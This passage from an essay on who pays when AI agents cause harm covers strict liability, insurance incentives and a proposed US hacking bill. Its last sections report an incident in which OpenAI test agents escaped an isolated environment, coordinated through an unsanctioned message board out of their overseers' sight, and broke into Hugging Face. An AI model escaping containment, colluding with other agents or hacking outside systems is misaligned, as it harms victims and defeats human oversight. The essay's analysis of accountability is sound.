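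Other members of the Singapore group doubted that victims could win such cases in practice. Alice's cloud company would need expensive experts and access to private code and training data to prove what caused the hack. The agent's recorded reasoning might not help, because a model's explanation does not always match how it reached its decision. A court could also find the harm too remote, since few people would expect a class booking to end in a cyberattack. If everyone had taken reasonable care, the victims might have nobody to claim from.

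Laws that depend on what a person knew or intended also fit agents badly. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case from 2020, a glitch led trading software to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Most of the judges looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. That test makes sense for software that follows fixed rules, but an agent may do something its programmer never considered. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, generally requires intentional access, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

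Existing law is probably good enough to identify someone to sue in most cases. It is much less likely to compensate a person whose identity was stolen after an agent she did not know existed broke into a company she had never heard of. The difference between having someone to sue and being compensated matters more as more companies are involved.

### Liability without proof of fault

The Singapore group considered making companies liable without proof that they had been careless. The model developer, the seller and the business using the agent could share this liability, with one of them paying the victim first and then recovering the others' shares from them. The law could also cap the amount or apply the rule only to high-risk uses. Some members worried that open-ended liability would discourage companies from offering agents, and that users would be less careful if someone else paid.

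The European Union takes this approach for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers AI systems that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can sometimes presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof too difficult. A maker cannot use a contract to avoid liability to the injured person.

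The directive would do little for the victims of Alice's assistant. It compensates only individuals, so the cloud company could not claim. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss or corruption of private data, but not the purely financial losses that the identity thieves caused. A maker can also usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could matter a great deal when an agent behaves unexpectedly.

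Between businesses, contract terms often determine who pays for an AI's mistakes. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" for them. IDx-DR's maker, by contrast, promises clinics that it will take responsibility for its system's mistakes.

The provider can reasonably argue for such terms because the customer chooses the task, gives the agent its passwords and decides how closely to watch it. But the customer cannot retrain the model or inspect it properly, so the terms also make the customer pay for faults that only the provider can fix. The terms do not bind outsiders, who can still try to sue the provider. IMDA warns that if every company in the chain disclaims liability, the user can end up bearing the loss, and is often the least able to understand the risk or pay for it.

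### A company with too little to lose

Liability deters a company only if it has something to lose. "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, analyses how well liability deters people who cannot pay what a court orders.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing US$10 million of harm in a year. A US$50,000 precaution would reduce the chance to 0.2%. The table shows what two companies would expect to pay if they were liable for any harm the agent caused.

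| Company | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay the full $10 million | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Has only $2 million to lose | $20,000 | $4,000 | $16,000 |

The precaution prevents $80,000 of expected harm, so it is well worth $50,000. The richer company takes it. The poorer one saves only $16,000 and skips it, leaving other people to bear most of the risk. In general, a company takes the precaution if

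(p − q) × min(A, H) > c

where p and q are the chances of harm without and with the precaution, A is what the company has to lose, H is the harm and c is the cost of the precaution. In this example the company needs more than $6.25 million to lose.

Under negligence law, a company that took the precaution would owe nothing even if the harm occurred. The precaution would then remove the company's entire 1% chance of losing its assets, so $5 million in assets would be enough to make the precaution worth taking. But this works only if courts can tell which companies were careful, and the victims of careful companies get no compensation.

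The example also answers another concern from some of the Singapore group, that liability without fault treats careful and careless companies the same. Both pay the same after an accident, but the careful company has fewer accidents. A company that can pay for the harm it causes therefore still has a good reason to test its agents.

Compulsory insurance can correct the poorer company's incentive if the insurer can check whether the company has taken the precaution. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, full cover would cost $100,000 a year without the precaution and $20,000 with it, so the company would spend $50,000 on the precaution to save $80,000 in premiums. A low limit on the cover would weaken this effect. The limit would need to be at least about $4.25 million, which together with the company's own $2 million reaches the $6.25 million threshold.

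If an insurer cannot tell which companies are careful, insurance can discourage precautions. An uninsured company with $8 million to lose would take the precaution because doing so saves it $64,000. If it had full cover at the same price with or without the precaution, it would save nothing by taking it. An insurer could fairly easily check an agent's spending limits, logs and access to passwords. It would be much harder to assess how the agent would behave in situations nobody has tested, and insurers have few past claims to go on.

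Compulsory insurance can also stop activities that do more harm than good. Suppose the poorer company earns $60,000 a year from the agent, before counting any harm. Without insurance, it expects to lose only $20,000, so it runs the agent. With insurance, the precaution and the premium together cost $70,000, so it stops running the agent.

Holding the maker liable works if it has enough money and controls the precaution. A maker worth billions would spend $50,000 to avoid $80,000 in expected claims, particularly if the same improvement protected thousands of customers. But if the precaution is up to the customer, such as keeping certain passwords from the agent, the maker must get customers to take it through its contracts or the product's design. A start-up with $2 million has the same weak incentive as a small customer. A large company can also create that problem deliberately by running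 its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed extending American hacking law to AI agents. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not use reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

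Under the bill, prosecutors would not have to show that the developer intended the agent to break in anywhere. Criminal penalties could also deter people at companies with little money to lose. Murphy says the heads of large AI companies would have to "develop responsibly or face prison time".

Hawley compares agents to ordinary products, telling a Senate hearing that "at the end of the day, they're a product," according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. But his bill is narrower than the European directive, because it would not make a developer pay if it had used reasonable safeguards. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not help a hotel whose agent bought the wrong mattresses or a traveller whose chatbot invented a discount.

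The senators introduced the bill on 1 October 2026, as Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026), and it was still pending on 9 November. Its prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation. The White House prefers voluntary commitments, which it calls "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal told the hearing that companies could choose to stop being morally bound.

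### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly the next day, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). METR later found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate, and that about 700 had carried out the attack.

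The agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, so the limits on them failed. A record of which agent had delegated what would not have been enough to stop them either, because they were communicating through an unauthorised channel. Their messages did help investigators reconstruct the attack, but the company running the agents did not connect them to the break-in until four days after the victim had disclosed it.

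OpenAI had both built the agents and set them to work, so identifying the responsible company should have been easy. It acknowledged what they had done and called it the most severe activity of its kind by its models so far. A Senate subcommittee examined the incident, and two lawsuits over the risks of OpenAI's products followed. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. Florida's attorney general sued both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI is contesting the nonprofit's suit, and points out that it published a report, slowed its development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards.

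Several of the legal remedies would have been of little use to Hugging Face. OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to a research model that it used only internally, so its contracts with customers did not matter. The European directive covers only products on the market or in service, and does not compensate companies. The Hawley-Murphy bill fits the case better. According to METR's report, the agents were taking part in a test of hacking skills, so OpenAI could hardly have claimed not to know that they might be able to hack. A court would still have had to decide whether the supposedly isolated environment was a reasonable safeguard.

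Greater liability might have led OpenAI to build a more secure test environment or watch the agents more closely, which could have prevented the attack or ended it sooner. But OpenAI had more than $2 million to lose and already had strong reasons to keep its agents contained. Liability cannot reveal a weakness that a company has not found, or stop an agent that has already escaped.

It could also make companies less willing to admit what their agents have done. OpenAI's public account gave investigators and other developers useful information, but it could help people who want to sue. Painter asked the Senate for more public reporting of such incidents. A law could require prompt reports and punish concealment more severely than the incident itself, as Britain does in some cases for self-driving cars.

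Hawley gives the example of an agent that shuts down a hospital's emergency department. If patients died, a court could make the responsible company pay their families, but it could not undo the deaths. For agents that could cause that kind of harm, an independent inspector would need to check the test environment before the company switched them on.
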